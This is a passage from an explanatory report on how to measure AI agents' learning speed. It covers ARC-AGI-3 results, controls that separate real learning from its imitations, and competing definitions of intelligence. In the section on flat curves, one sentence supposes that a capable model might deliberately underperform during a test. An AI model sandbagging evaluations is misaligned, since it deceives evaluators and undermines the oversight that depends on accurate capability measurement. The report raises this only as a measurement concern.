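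The Duke team developed its harness on three games other than tr87 and bp35, so this contrast shows that the harness helped in some new games and not in others. ARC Prize instead took the contrast as evidence that a harness built for known games doesn't transfer to unfamiliar ones, and The Decoder described it the same way.

Han and colleagues' VISTA harness, which stores images for a model to look back at, also does very well on the public games. That success could come from better vision, better memory or both.

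### Recordings of people thinking aloud

The best agents need fewer moves than people, but action counts don't show where they save them. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud as they played the 25 public games. They compared 144 successful games by 64 people with 119 successful games by language-model agents with strong harnesses. They listed 354 mechanisms, such as "clicking a green support removes it", and recorded when each one first took effect and when the player first showed that they understood it.

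| Average number of actions | People | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| From a mechanism's first effect to the player's understanding of it | 90.8 | 24.4 |
| From understanding all the main mechanisms to finishing the level | 95.1 | 49.2 |

The agents apparently needed fewer actions than people both to learn the rules and to use them. But the study wasn't designed to measure speed. The researchers told people that a detailed commentary mattered more than finishing quickly, and gave them up to an hour per game. People may also have understood some rules before mentioning them, whereas the agents wrote down their conclusions in notes and code. A language model did much of the labelling, though the researchers checked 100 of its labels for the moment of understanding and found 97 correct.

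People and agents had a lot in common. Both compared the games to familiar ones. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from Mario, and an agent said another game was like peg solitaire. Both sometimes understood a mechanism before it had taken effect, agents 7% to 11% of the time and people 4%. Both corrected about three-quarters of their mistaken conclusions about the rules.

People were more willing than agents to work with a rough idea. One person noticed that an enemy followed their path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind it would be. An agent playing the same game recorded the exact rows an enemy patrolled and how many moves it took to return. Approximate descriptions like that person's appeared in half of the human games and 14% of the agents' games.

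People also explored more often without a particular theory in mind. Such exploration made up 41% of their information-gathering actions and 11% of the agents', although another 36% of the agents' information-gathering actions combined several purposes. ARC-AGI-3's small, predictable grids suit an agent that writes everything down precisely. Liu and colleagues suggest that future tests should include worlds too complex to model exactly, where a rough understanding would be more useful.

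### Video games made for people

Language-model agents can also play commercial games, which have richer worlds than ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only what was on the screen. The model also completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Both tasks are long and complicated, but without a count of actions or a comparison with new human players, the results don't show how quickly the model learned. Slay the Spire 2 is also a sequel, so the model may have already known much of the strategy.

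DeepMind's SIMA 2, presented in November 2025, plays 3D games from the picture on the screen, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It is built on Google's language model Gemini and follows instructions from a person. DeepMind tested how often it completed tasks in games that were not in its training, including the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. This test measures success in a new game, but not how much experience the agent needs there. SIMA 2 can also improve by practising on its own, but this changes the weights, because DeepMind trains a later version on the recorded play.

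## When does an adaptation curve mislead?

An agent's scores can rise from trial to trial even though it has learned nothing, or stay level even though it is able to learn. Testers who look only at the curve can therefore misjudge the agent's ability to learn. They can catch many of these errors with a few extra experiments.

### Scores that rise without learning

A robot that has trained in thousands of kitchens might spend its first trial finding out which of them a new kitchen resembles, then carry out a routine it already knows. Its memory would raise its score only by helping it recognise a familiar task.

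A curve showing the share of tasks solved at least once can rise even if the agent remembers nothing between trials. If an agent has an independent 30% chance of success on every trial, that share climbs from 30% after one trial to 51% after two and 83% after five. Plotting the success rate on each separate trial avoids this problem, because that rate stays at 30%.

Repeated attempts alone can raise a score substantially. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested the language model GPT-4.1 on a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. It solved 6% of the puzzles with one attempt each, and 49% when a puzzle counted as solved if any of many independent attempts succeeded. When its context also held its earlier attempts and their scores, it solved 90% within 50 trials. Only the gain from 49% to 90% needs an explanation other than repetition. Scoring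 each task before the agent gets any feedback on it, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

An adaptation curve can also improve because difficult runs fail and drop out of the average. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) describes this risk in simulated tests of how quickly a hand can flip a cube 50 times. Suppose 40 runs under easy conditions take 4 seconds per flip, and 40 under hard conditions take 8 seconds. If half of the remaining hard runs end in a dropped cube after each flip, the average time falls from 6.0 seconds on the first flip to 5.3 on the second and 4.8 on the third, although no hand has become faster. OpenAI's researchers therefore averaged only over runs that reached 50 flips, and plotted the failures separately.

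An agent can also score respectably from the start without understanding the task. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) presents a DeepMind game in which players dip stones into potions to make them more valuable. The potions' effects stay the same for ten trials and then change. Two trained agents scored 140 and 156 points. A simple program that used random potions until a stone reached its highest value scored 146, while a program that kept track of every possible set of rules scored 284. The better agent also used as many potions on the tenth trial as on the first. Without the random program for comparison, a reader might have interpreted 156 points as partial learning.

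### Reading the hidden factor from the current state

Many tests vary a physical parameter, such as gravity, on the assumption that an agent needs memory to work out its value. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail. In its main example, an agent moves around a small square grid while a hidden wind pushes it to one side. The agent drifts downwind, so even an agent with no memory can soon infer the wind's direction from its own position.

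Predictive headroom measures how much remains to be inferred. It is the information that the hidden factor adds about the next state when the current state and action are already known:

headroom = H(s′ | s, a) − H(s′ | s, a, w)

Here H is uncertainty, s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and w is the hidden factor. Suppose a wind blows east or west with equal probability and always moves the agent one cell along a corridor. The agent starts in the middle, and revealing the wind would settle whether it moves east or west, so the headroom is 0.69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Later the agent is at the east end and the wind is 98% likely to be blowing east, so the headroom is only about 0.10 nats.

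Smirnov and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes of random actions in each of three simulated worlds. They first calculated how much the hidden factor would reveal under a neutral reference, which in the grid worlds weighted every position, direction and action equally. They then repeated the calculation using only the situations the agent visited, and finally accounted for what each situation already revealed about the hidden factor. The last column is the headroom.

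| World | Hidden factor | Neutral reference | Visited situations only | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Direction and strength of the wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | How often actions fail | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | Which of four corners pulls the agent | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In the wind world, the first drop happens partly because the agent spends time against walls, where weak and strong winds towards the wall have the same effect. The second drop, from 0.620 to 0.077, happens mainly because the agent can infer the wind from its position. The resistance world has low headroom because knowing the failure rate never helped much in predicting the next state.

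The researchers then moved the agent to a random position and direction at regular intervals while the wind stayed the same. Headroom rose from 0.078 without resets to 0.411 with a reset every ten steps, and to 0.723 with one every two steps. The new position gave no information about the wind, so an agent would have needed memory to know what the wind was. Some of the increase may have come because the resets spread the agent over more of the grid. In the attractor world, resetting only the position raised headroom from 0.112 to just 0.143, because the agent's velocity still showed which corner was pulling it. Resetting both position and velocity raised headroom to 0.473.

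An agent may therefore do well without remembering anything if a benchmark only randomises physics. Vintix II's high scores under altered gravity may not show that it uses memory, since the speed and posture of a simulated body may reveal how strong gravity is. A small advantage for agents with memory is equally hard to interpret, because there may have been little for memory to add. Widening the range of the parameter does not reliably solve this, since a stronger wind also pushes the agent to the wall sooner. Smirnov and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers report headroom along with the parameters they randomise.

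These figures apply to random actions in artificial worlds. A trained agent visits different states, so a tester would have to measure its headroom separately. Headroom also concerns predicting the next step, and a hidden factor can affect that prediction without changing which action earns the most reward.

### Controls that separate learning from its imitations

Five experiments can show whether a rising curve depends on what the agent has experienced.

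| Control | Result if the agent learns from its experience | Result that suggests another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory between trials | Scores return to the first-trial level | Scores hardly change |
| Insert another task's history | The agent acts as if it were in the other task, or does worse | Any history helps as much as the right one |
| Scramble the rewards | Improvement slows, stops or reverses | The curve keeps its shape |
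| Change the rule midway | The score drops, then recovers | The score never drops, so the rule may not have mattered |
| Compare with an agent trained on single trials | Only the agent trained over several trials improves | Both agents improve equally |

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, trained an agent to find a hidden key and then a door in a dark room, over repeated trials in the same room. The agent kept up to 32 recent steps in full and compressed everything older into a short summary. In new rooms it opened 29.1 doors in 500 steps, while a version trained without the summary opened 2.0. Erasing the summary every 32 steps removed its benefit in all four environments they tested.

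In two of the environments, the agent did much worse with its summary erased than the version trained without one. Part of the drop must therefore have come from disrupting a network that relied on its summary, so a tester who only wipes the memory will overestimate what the agent had learned.

The physical state left over from earlier in a run can have the opposite effect. OpenAI's simulated hand took about 5.6 seconds for its first flip of a cube and about 4 seconds per flip later on. When the researchers erased its memory partway through a run, the next flip took longer and the hand then sped up again, as expected if it had been learning. But that flip was still faster than the first one, because the cube was already in a convenient position. Testers should reset the environment as well as the memory.

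When Wang, Xue and colleagues replaced the agent's summary with one from a different room, the agent looked for the key where that room's key had been. This is stronger evidence that the agent uses its summary than a wipe would provide, because general disruption would not send the agent to one particular wrong place.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports both tests for language-model agents that save notes in files. Replacing the agents' notes with blank ones lowered the average success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and replacing them with notes of similar length from another task in the same environment lowered it by 11.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore depended on having the right notes.

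If an agent improves by trial and error, its progress should depend on which attempts are rewarded. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave language models their earlier attempts at programming tasks and simulated science experiments, each with its reward. The models improved over repeated trials, but their improvement curves hardly changed when the researchers reversed the rewards, replaced them with random values or removed them.

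The models were largely imitating what they saw. In one test, the share of a model's programs that matched one of ten stored attempts rose from 16.3% to 34.3% when the model was shown those attempts without rewards. Adding a reward to an attempt changed the probability of repeating it in the right direction, but by at most 14% as much as showing the attempt had. Attempts with their lines in the wrong order worked about as well as intact ones, but attempts at a different task lowered the score.

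Kwon and colleagues also sorted 360 combinations of model and task, and found only 14 in which the true rewards beat both random sampling and the two kinds of false reward. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, probably because many scores tied and the researchers counted ties as insensitive to reward. Showing attempts improved the score in 147 of the combinations. If rewards made no difference and scores never tied, the true rewards would beat both kinds of false reward by chance in at least a third of those 147, but they did so in only about a tenth.

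Song and colleagues, by contrast, found that setting every reward to zero lowered the gains on puzzles, creative writing and science experiments. They used larger models, mainly GPT-4.1, while Kwon and colleagues tested no very large models. They also plotted the best score so far, whereas Kwon and colleagues plotted the score on each trial. In another experiment, a model tried to reconstruct the abstracts of research papers published after its training data ended. The model kept improving over 200 trials with rewards, while independent attempts soon levelled off. Whether a language model learns from rewards in its context evidently depends on the model and the task, so each new agent needs its own test.

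The control is also unsuitable for games in which the agent can see that it has finished a level. The agent doesn't need a reward to know this, so false rewards may make no difference even when it is learning well.

An adaptation curve from an unchanging environment doesn't show whether an agent can replace what it has learned. Wang, Xue and colleagues extended their dark-room test to 4,000 steps. In an unchanged room, the agent with the summary opened 46.0 doors in the last 500 steps, compared with 40.6 for a standard recurrent network. When a new room replaced the old one every 500 steps, their averages in the later rooms fell to 9.4 and 1.6, respectively. The two agents were similarly good at using what they had learned, but the recurrent network could seldom replace it, and the agent with the summary recovered in only about a third of the new rooms.

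An agent that fails to recover from a change may still have learned something before it. When researchers disabled a joint in OpenAI's hand in the middle of a run, the hand adjusted but never performed quite as well as hands that had started with a broken joint. The researchers suggest that its memory may have already settled on the earlier conditions. Recovery can also be very fast. In *MELD* (2020), a simulated running robot was given three different target speeds in succession and matched each within a few steps.

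Comparing an agent with one trained on single trials, as AdA's developers did to check first-trial scores, can also show whether a test needs memory. In one of Wang, Xue and colleagues' mazes, the agent reached 80% of its goals in a single trial, but the version trained without a summary reached 74%, so a high score in that maze is weak evidence of long-term memory.

### Changing the evidence

Wiping or transplanting an agent's memory changes all of it at once. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, propose changing one piece of evidence and checking whether the agent revises the belief that evidence bears on. The tester saves the game and the agent's memory, then continues from that point several times with different evidence.

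One example is r11l, an ARC-AGI-3 game in which the player moves an object by its two ends, one white and one dark grey. An agent might conclude that the white end can move and the dark grey end is fixed.

| Branch | What the agent observes | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Clicking the dark grey end swaps the roles of the two ends | Drop the claim that the dark grey end is fixed |
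| Confirming | Clicking a black cell moves the white end there | Keep the claim that the white end can move |
| Irrelevant | Clicking an obstacle does nothing | Keep both claims |
| No new evidence | Nothing informative | Carry on as before |

An agent that revises its belief only in the branch where new evidence contradicts it is responding to the evidence, while an agent that revises it in every branch is unstable. An agent that keeps clicking different cells until it wins may get the same final score by searching, without revising any belief. To distinguish these cases, the tester records the agent's plan or next action before and after the new evidence, and gives every branch the same number of actions and the same amount of computation. An agent that chooses actions partly at random needs several runs per branch.

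Kim and Kim also suggest altering the task. In one set of coloured-grid puzzles, single cells fall to the bottom of their columns. Making the background grey doesn't change this rule, so an agent that has understood it should still succeed. If the rule changes so that connected cells fall together as one object, the agent should change its answer. The tester should write down the expected response before seeing what the agent does.

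Kim and Kim propose this method but report no results from any model. It suits language-model agents, which can state their beliefs, better than control agents that only output button presses. The tester can observe only a control agent's next actions, and different beliefs may lead to the same action. It can also be hard to find evidence that is completely irrelevant. For example, the obstacle in r11l doesn't show which end can move, but it does show where an end can't go.

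### Flat curves that hide an ability

An agent can't learn from a failure that has left its context. *MEM* (2026) describes robots that repeatedly failed to pick up chopsticks from a table of unfamiliar height, or pulled at the wrong side of a fridge door. Developers then gave the policy a memory and trained it on human corrections, with the failed attempt kept in its context. The new policy could change its approach after a failure. The extra training contributed too, but without the memory the policy would have had no record of what it had just tried.

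Keeping more history can hurt an agent's performance. In the unchanged dark room, an agent that kept its entire history opened 28.2 doors in the last 500 of 4,000 steps, while the agent with a summary opened 46.0. The two had performed similarly over 500 steps, the length they were trained on. A curve that falls after many trials may therefore show only that the history has grown longer than any in training. For language models, the harness can have the same effect, since GPT-6 Astra scored very differently with two harnesses.

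**Unfamiliar inputs or controls.** An agent may be able to use information but unable to extract it from what it sees. Wang, King and colleagues tested this by telling their Alchemy agent the game's hidden rules. In a version that used lists of features instead of images, the agent's score rose almost to the ideal. In the 3D version it rose much less, until they also gave the agent the feature lists.

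The agent was then retrained with extra exercises, such as counting the stones and potions of each kind. In the version with lists, the new agent came close to the ideal score without being told the rules, and it used fewer potions as the trials went on. The original agent's flat curve accurately described that agent, but it did not show that a network of this design was unable to learn the game.

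*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes how training can teach an agent to avoid exploring, and therefore learning. Suppose one lever always pays 5 points, while the others pay 3 on average but include one that pays 10. Early in training, the agent can't yet remember and reuse a good lever, so each time it tries one of the others it earns 2 points less on average and gains no later benefit. Training on total reward therefore favours the safe lever. Once the agent stops exploring, it no longer gets the practice it would need to make exploration worthwhile.

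On a problem of this type, RL² earned a total reward of 56.1. Norman and Clune trained one policy only to explore and another only to use what the first had found, then ran them in turn. Together, the two policies earned 127.7, slightly more than Thompson sampling's 123.3. In a maze with the same difficulty, RL² earned nothing and their method earned 0.47. When they removed the short-term cost of exploring from two of their three problems, the standard agents did much better, so the agents' flat curves had come from the way the rewards were arranged during training.

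**Poor prompting** can hide a skill that an agent has. Vintix II did better on unfamiliar manipulation tasks with demonstrations than without them, and a single instruction changed coding agents' scores on ARC-AGI-3. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might make language models respond more strongly to rewards. A capable model might also deliberately underperform during a test, and a flat curve alone would not be enough to detect this.

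### What to vary before reporting a failure

A low score is a lower bound on what an agent can do, because the agent might do better under other conditions. Before reporting that a specialised agent cannot adapt, a tester should try changing the test conditions.

| What to vary | What an improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| The length of the context, both shorter and longer | The agent was losing evidence, or had more history than it could handle |
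| The number and length of trials | The agent needed more experience, or had passed the limits of its training |
| The format of observations and controls | The difficulty was in seeing or acting |
| A demonstration in the context | The agent can use information but doesn't find it alone |
| Forced or rewarded exploration on early trials | Training had discouraged the agent from exploring |
| Instructions, reasoning effort and harness, for language models | The original test did not prompt the agent well |
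| The hidden factor, revealed to the agent | The agent could do the task but had not worked out the hidden factor |

Some agents will need further training before they can use a new input, and the result then applies to the retrained agent. If the agent still fails when it is given the hidden factor, something else is stopping it, and the test can't measure how well it learns. If it succeeds only when given the hidden factor, and none of the other changes helps, the evidence for a real failure to adapt is much stronger. Even so, the report should state the conditions, for example that the agent did not improve over 25 trials from a cold start with 2,500 steps of context.

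## Is fast adaptation evidence of general competence?

Researchers have hardly tested whether control agents that learn quickly from their own experience, on tasks kept out of training, also cope with many other unfamiliar tasks. There are good theoretical reasons to treat fast learning as a sign of general competence, and one influential definition of intelligence is based on it, but some very narrow systems also adapt quickly.

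### Intelligence as efficient learning

The main argument for speed comes from François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet pointed out that high skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. The paper instead defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system learns new tasks relative to what it already knew and how much experience it had. A simplified version of the formula is

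intelligence = average over tasks of [S × G / (P + E)]

S is the level of skill the system reaches. G is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the system has to work out because practice doesn't supply it. P is the share it had at the start (its priors), and E is the share that its experience revealed. The full formula also weights some tasks more than others and averages over different courses of training.

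Agents A and B, whose adaptation curves we compared earlier, scored 0.85 and 0.80 on their fifth trial. Suppose A got 80% of what it needed from training and 10% from its trials, while B got 10% from training and 30% from its trials. If G is 0.5 for both, A's result is 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.47, and B's is 0.80 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.0. By this measure, B is about twice as intelligent as A, despite its lower final score.

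Adaptation speed is a rough measure of experience (E) and leaves out priors (P). A fast result is therefore evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense only if the tester has some idea of how much of the solution training had already supplied. Nobody can calculate the contributions of priors and experience exactly, because they depend on the shortest possible program that solves the task. *ARC-AGI-3* avoids the calculation by trying to give every player the same priors. Its games rely on "Core Knowledge": that objects persist, that some shapes are symmetrical or enclosed, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

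*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. On that view, adaptation speed is relevant evidence of intelligence but can't be the whole measure.

### Intelligence as success in every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is

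Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale that never exceeds 1. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

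Legg and Hutter argue that a simple learning program has higher universal intelligence than the chess computer Deep Blue, their example of a narrow system. The program keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. It takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. This lets it exploit at least some pattern in a huge number of environments, while Deep Blue excels in one fairly complex environment and fails almost everywhere else.

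The measure also favours fast learners. Legg and Hutter argue that if an agent solves a hard problem immediately, it is drawing on experience, while if it takes a very long time, it may simply have tried everything. They see intelligence as the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. In one of their environments, the agent earns reward by alternating between two actions, and the available reward halves with every cycle. An agent that discovers the pattern three cycles late has lost seven-eighths of what it could have earned.

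Legg and Hutter differ from Chollet mainly on prior knowledge. Their measure counts reward regardless of how the agent acquired its ability. If A and B earned rewards in proportion to their scores over five trials, A's total would be 4.13 and B's 2.62, so A would rank above B, whereas Chollet's formula ranks B above A. An agent that started with a good policy for every common environment could score very well on Legg and Hutter's measure while learning almost nothing.

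Universal intelligence is also hard to turn into a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that it is only asymptotically computable, so a program can approach the true value but never calculate it exactly. A practical test can only sample environments. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language the tester uses to measure complexity.

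Giving simple environments extra weight is also controversial. Legg and Hutter defend it by pointing out that intelligence tests already reward a preference for simple explanations. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to simplicity. The dispute matters for adaptation tests because most of them use simple artificial worlds. If simple environments deserve most of the weight, small mazes and grid games are a reasonable place to measure intelligence. Otherwise, testers need separate evidence that success in them carries over to more complicated environments.

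Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) measure different quantities, so the same system can qualify as AGI under one definition and not under another. This explains part of the disagreement about whether fast adaptation is evidence of general competence. Chollet's definition equates general intelligence with efficient learning over a wide range of tasks, so the only question for those who accept it is whether a test measures that efficiency properly. If general competence instead means success at many different tasks, speed is at best a sign of it, and researchers have to show that systems that adapt quickly also tend to succeed at many tasks.

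### Do the tasks cover what "general" means?

Psychologists judge a test of something they can't observe directly, such as personality, by its construct validity, which is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. AI researchers have begun to apply the same standard, mostly to language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles that introduced them offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

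A test of general competence needs content validity, which means that its tasks represent all the important aspects of general competence. Current adaptation tests fall far short of this. Meta-World has only one simulated arm. AdA had almost no practice in XLand at pushing one object with another, and it couldn't learn to do so during the test. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

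Designers can also narrow a test through the tasks they select. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles large numbers. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people had finished. That makes the comparison with people fairer, but it removes any game that people find nearly impossible but another kind of learner might find easy.

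A task may not require the ability it is meant to test. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an evaluation of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. AdA's developers guarded against this during training by comparing the agent with a policy that did nothing, and test designers can make the same comparison.

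Even with a good set of tasks, combining everything into one score can lose information. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of an ability separately. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four: exploring, modelling the environment, setting goals, and planning. But its score depends on the total number of actions. An agent that finds the rules in 10 actions and then needs 40 to carry out a clumsy plan gets the same score as a slower learner that finds them in 40 and finishes in 10 more.

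### Do fast learners in one place learn fast elsewhere?

A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same trait. If adaptation speed reflects general competence, agents that adapt quickly in mazes should also tend to adapt quickly with a robot arm and do well on other broad tests.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, refers to the century-old finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A short test can therefore be some evidence of a person's wider abilities, which is why it seems natural to treat fast adaptation as evidence of general competence. But a machine's abilities don't have to go together in this way, since developers can train one and neglect the rest.

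No one seems to have directly tested whether fast adaptation is evidence of general competence in control agents. A test would require measuring how fast many agents adapt in several unrelated families of tasks, but most studies compare a few agents on similar tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz note that all the meta-reinforcement learning studies they trace examine reward curves task by task, and they describe generalisation performance as "simply not quantifiable".

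The indirect evidence is mixed. RL² was nearly perfect at finding hidden goals in Meta-World but succeeded only a third of the time on new tasks with the same robot arm. MetaBFM adapted to new rewards for a walking body but failed on the same new arm tasks. Vintix II matched the expert in some domains and did worse than random in parts of another. Fast adaptation in one domain therefore doesn't guarantee it in another. But these results don't show whether the fastest agents in one family of tasks tend to be the fastest in others, because every agent might slow down on harder tasks while their ranking stayed the same.

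*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained language-model agents in one environment and tested them in others. Most of the agents improved even where the actions and the necessary knowledge were different, but they gained much less than in their training environment, and some got worse. The results also depended heavily on the test environment. The study measured the agents' scores but not how quickly they adapted.

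Language models' scores on different tests correlate strongly. Across 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, Zhu found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks. A single factor, which summarises what the benchmarks had in common, accounted for 74.5% of the variation they shared. None of the benchmarks measured adaptation speed, but the result might suggest that an agent that does well on one test has a broad ability that helps it everywhere.

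Adaptation speed may also go with other abilities simply because developers improved everything at once, if the fastest learners are the newest and largest models. Zhu's main factor was closely related to release date, because newer models tend to be better at most things. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share to 59.6%, though the estimate was so uncertain that the share may not have fallen at all. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in another collection of language-model results appeared to be a proxy for model size.

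A similar study of control agents should account for network size and amount of training. Suppose large agents adapt faster than small ones in both mazes and arm tasks, but among agents of the same size, speed in mazes is unrelated to speed in arm tasks. The overall correlation would be high, but the maze test would not help a tester predict which of two equally large agents would adapt faster to arm tasks.

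### Can a narrow system score high?

A test has discriminant validity if its results don't correlate too closely with the results of tests that measure different qualities. If fast adaptation is evidence of general competence, a system without general competence should rarely adapt quickly.

Narrow systems do very well in simple tests. Thompson sampling finds the best of several levers about as quickly as most trained agents, and it can't do anything else. Narrow systems can also do well in harder tests, to some degree. StochasticGoose won the ARC-AGI-3 preview without understanding the games, although it was far slower than people.

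General systems can also be slow, as GPT-6 Astra was with the unfamiliar robot bodies in *OmniAct*.

A fast result is stronger evidence of general competence when fewer narrow agents produce one. Suppose 10% of the agents a tester might encounter are broadly competent, and 80% of those pass a speed test. If 40% of narrow agents also pass, the probability that a passing agent is broadly competent is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36), or about 18%. If only 4% of narrow agents pass and nothing else changes, the probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.036), or about 69%.

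A test's format can also make it measure the wrong quality. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 language models. Two benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, often agreed no more closely than a benchmark for reasoning and one for knowledge. In a subset of the benchmarks, sharing an answer format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as testing the same ability.

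The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy scores ranked models more like a reasoning test would. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Similarly, an agent might learn slowly in a maze because it explores poorly or because it steers badly.

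Desai and colleagues used only tasks with a single question and answer, so their results may not apply to agents that act over many steps. But their method, adapted from psychology, would work for control agents too. It involves measuring more than one quality in more than one setting and comparing the correlations. For example, a researcher could measure learning speed and first-trial scores for the same agents, both in mazes and with a robot arm.

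| Pair of measurements | Expected correlation if speed is a general quality |
|---|---|
| Speed in mazes and speed with the arm | High |
| Speed in mazes and first-trial score in mazes | Lower |
| Speed in mazes and first-trial score with the arm | Lowest |

If agents' adaptation speed in mazes correlated more strongly with their first-trial maze scores than with their adaptation speed on the robot arm, the maze test would mostly measure skill at mazes.

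### Does speed predict success outside the test?

A test has predictive validity if its results forecast later performance. For household robots, one could measure how fast each robot learns in simulated kitchens, then check whether the faster learners work better after a week in real ones. There seems to be no published study of this kind for control agents.

*ARC-AGI-3* claims that the earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks had predictive power. It reports that language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years even as they grew larger, and that scores rose sharply only with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 then coincided with the rise of useful coding agents. The benchmarks therefore seem to have detected an important change that many other tests missed.

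This is interesting evidence, but there isn't much of it. It comes from one or two industry-wide changes, viewed in retrospect, during a period when models were improving in many ways. It doesn't show that, of two models released at the same time, the one with the higher ARC-AGI score would be more useful. The same paper suggests that later models had trained on similar puzzles, which would weaken the connection between the score and anything outside the test. Those benchmarks also provided examples of each rule instead of letting the model find its own evidence, so they measured a different kind of learning from the kind an adaptation curve measures.

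A good forecast should also add information that other scores don't provide. Zhu tested this on four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work and the use of software tools. A model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its economic scores. Using three factors instead of one average raised this slightly, to 81%. With decision-tree methods, which fitted the data less well, the single average predicted better than the three factors.

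In a separate analysis, the economic benchmarks did not form a distinct factor. The two methods therefore gave different impressions of whether the benchmarks measured more than one ability, and Zhu recommends that developers say which kind of test supports their claims. Neither analysis used data from real jobs, so neither shows that a high score predicts good work. The equivalent study for a control agent would test whether learning speed and first-trial score together predict its performance in real kitchens better than first-trial score alone.

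### Is speed just a good match with training?

An agent that expects metal objects to combine adapts quickly when the right pair is metal and slowly when it is wooden. So whenever an agent adapts quickly, critics can argue that its developers happened to choose training tasks that suited the test.

Fast adaptation in a single environment is weak evidence of general competence, because the agent's assumptions may happen to suit that environment. All learners depend on assumptions, including people, who expect objects to stay where they left them, but some assumptions are useful in far more places than others. An agent that has learned to change one thing at a time and watch what happens will benefit in many environments, while a preference for metal helps in few. Testers can distinguish between the two by using tasks less and less like those in training. If the agent's speed came from a narrow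 match, that speed should quickly disappear.

### Should training count as experience?

AdA had trained for 100 billion steps before its few trials on a new task. The slowest learning rate in *PlayTrain* was 81 million steps for one game, and at that rate 100 billion steps would be enough to learn more than 1,200 games separately. The steps aren't equivalent, since the games differ from AdA's world, but the comparison gives an idea of how much experience an adaptation curve leaves out.

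Human adaptation curves leave out childhood and evolution, much as an agent's curve leaves out its training. This makes the comparison with people less one-sided, but it doesn't show that either learner is efficient. Whether the omission matters depends on the claim. A robot's owner who wants to know how soon it will be useful in a new kitchen can ignore the training, because it is already over. The source of the ability also doesn't matter under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. But anyone who calls the robot an efficient learner in Chollet's sense has to count the training, either as prior knowledge or as experience.

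### Could a slow learner be better in the end?

Legg and Hutter give an example in which the slower agent eventually earns more. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per cycle and never improves. Another spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2 points, and then earns 1.0 every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has 90 points and the second has 36. Their totals are equal at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles the second is ahead by 936 to 900.

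A short test would favor the first agent. Speed is still meaningful, but the length of the test should suit its purpose. A rescue robot may have only a few minutes to learn its way around a building, while a factory robot may do the same job for years. No single length is right for measuring general competence. Legg and Hutter rejected a fixed planning horizon for this reason, since looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Where a long test is impractical, testers can at least publish the whole curve and say whether the agent was still improving when they stopped.

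### Does the human yardstick favour human-like tasks?

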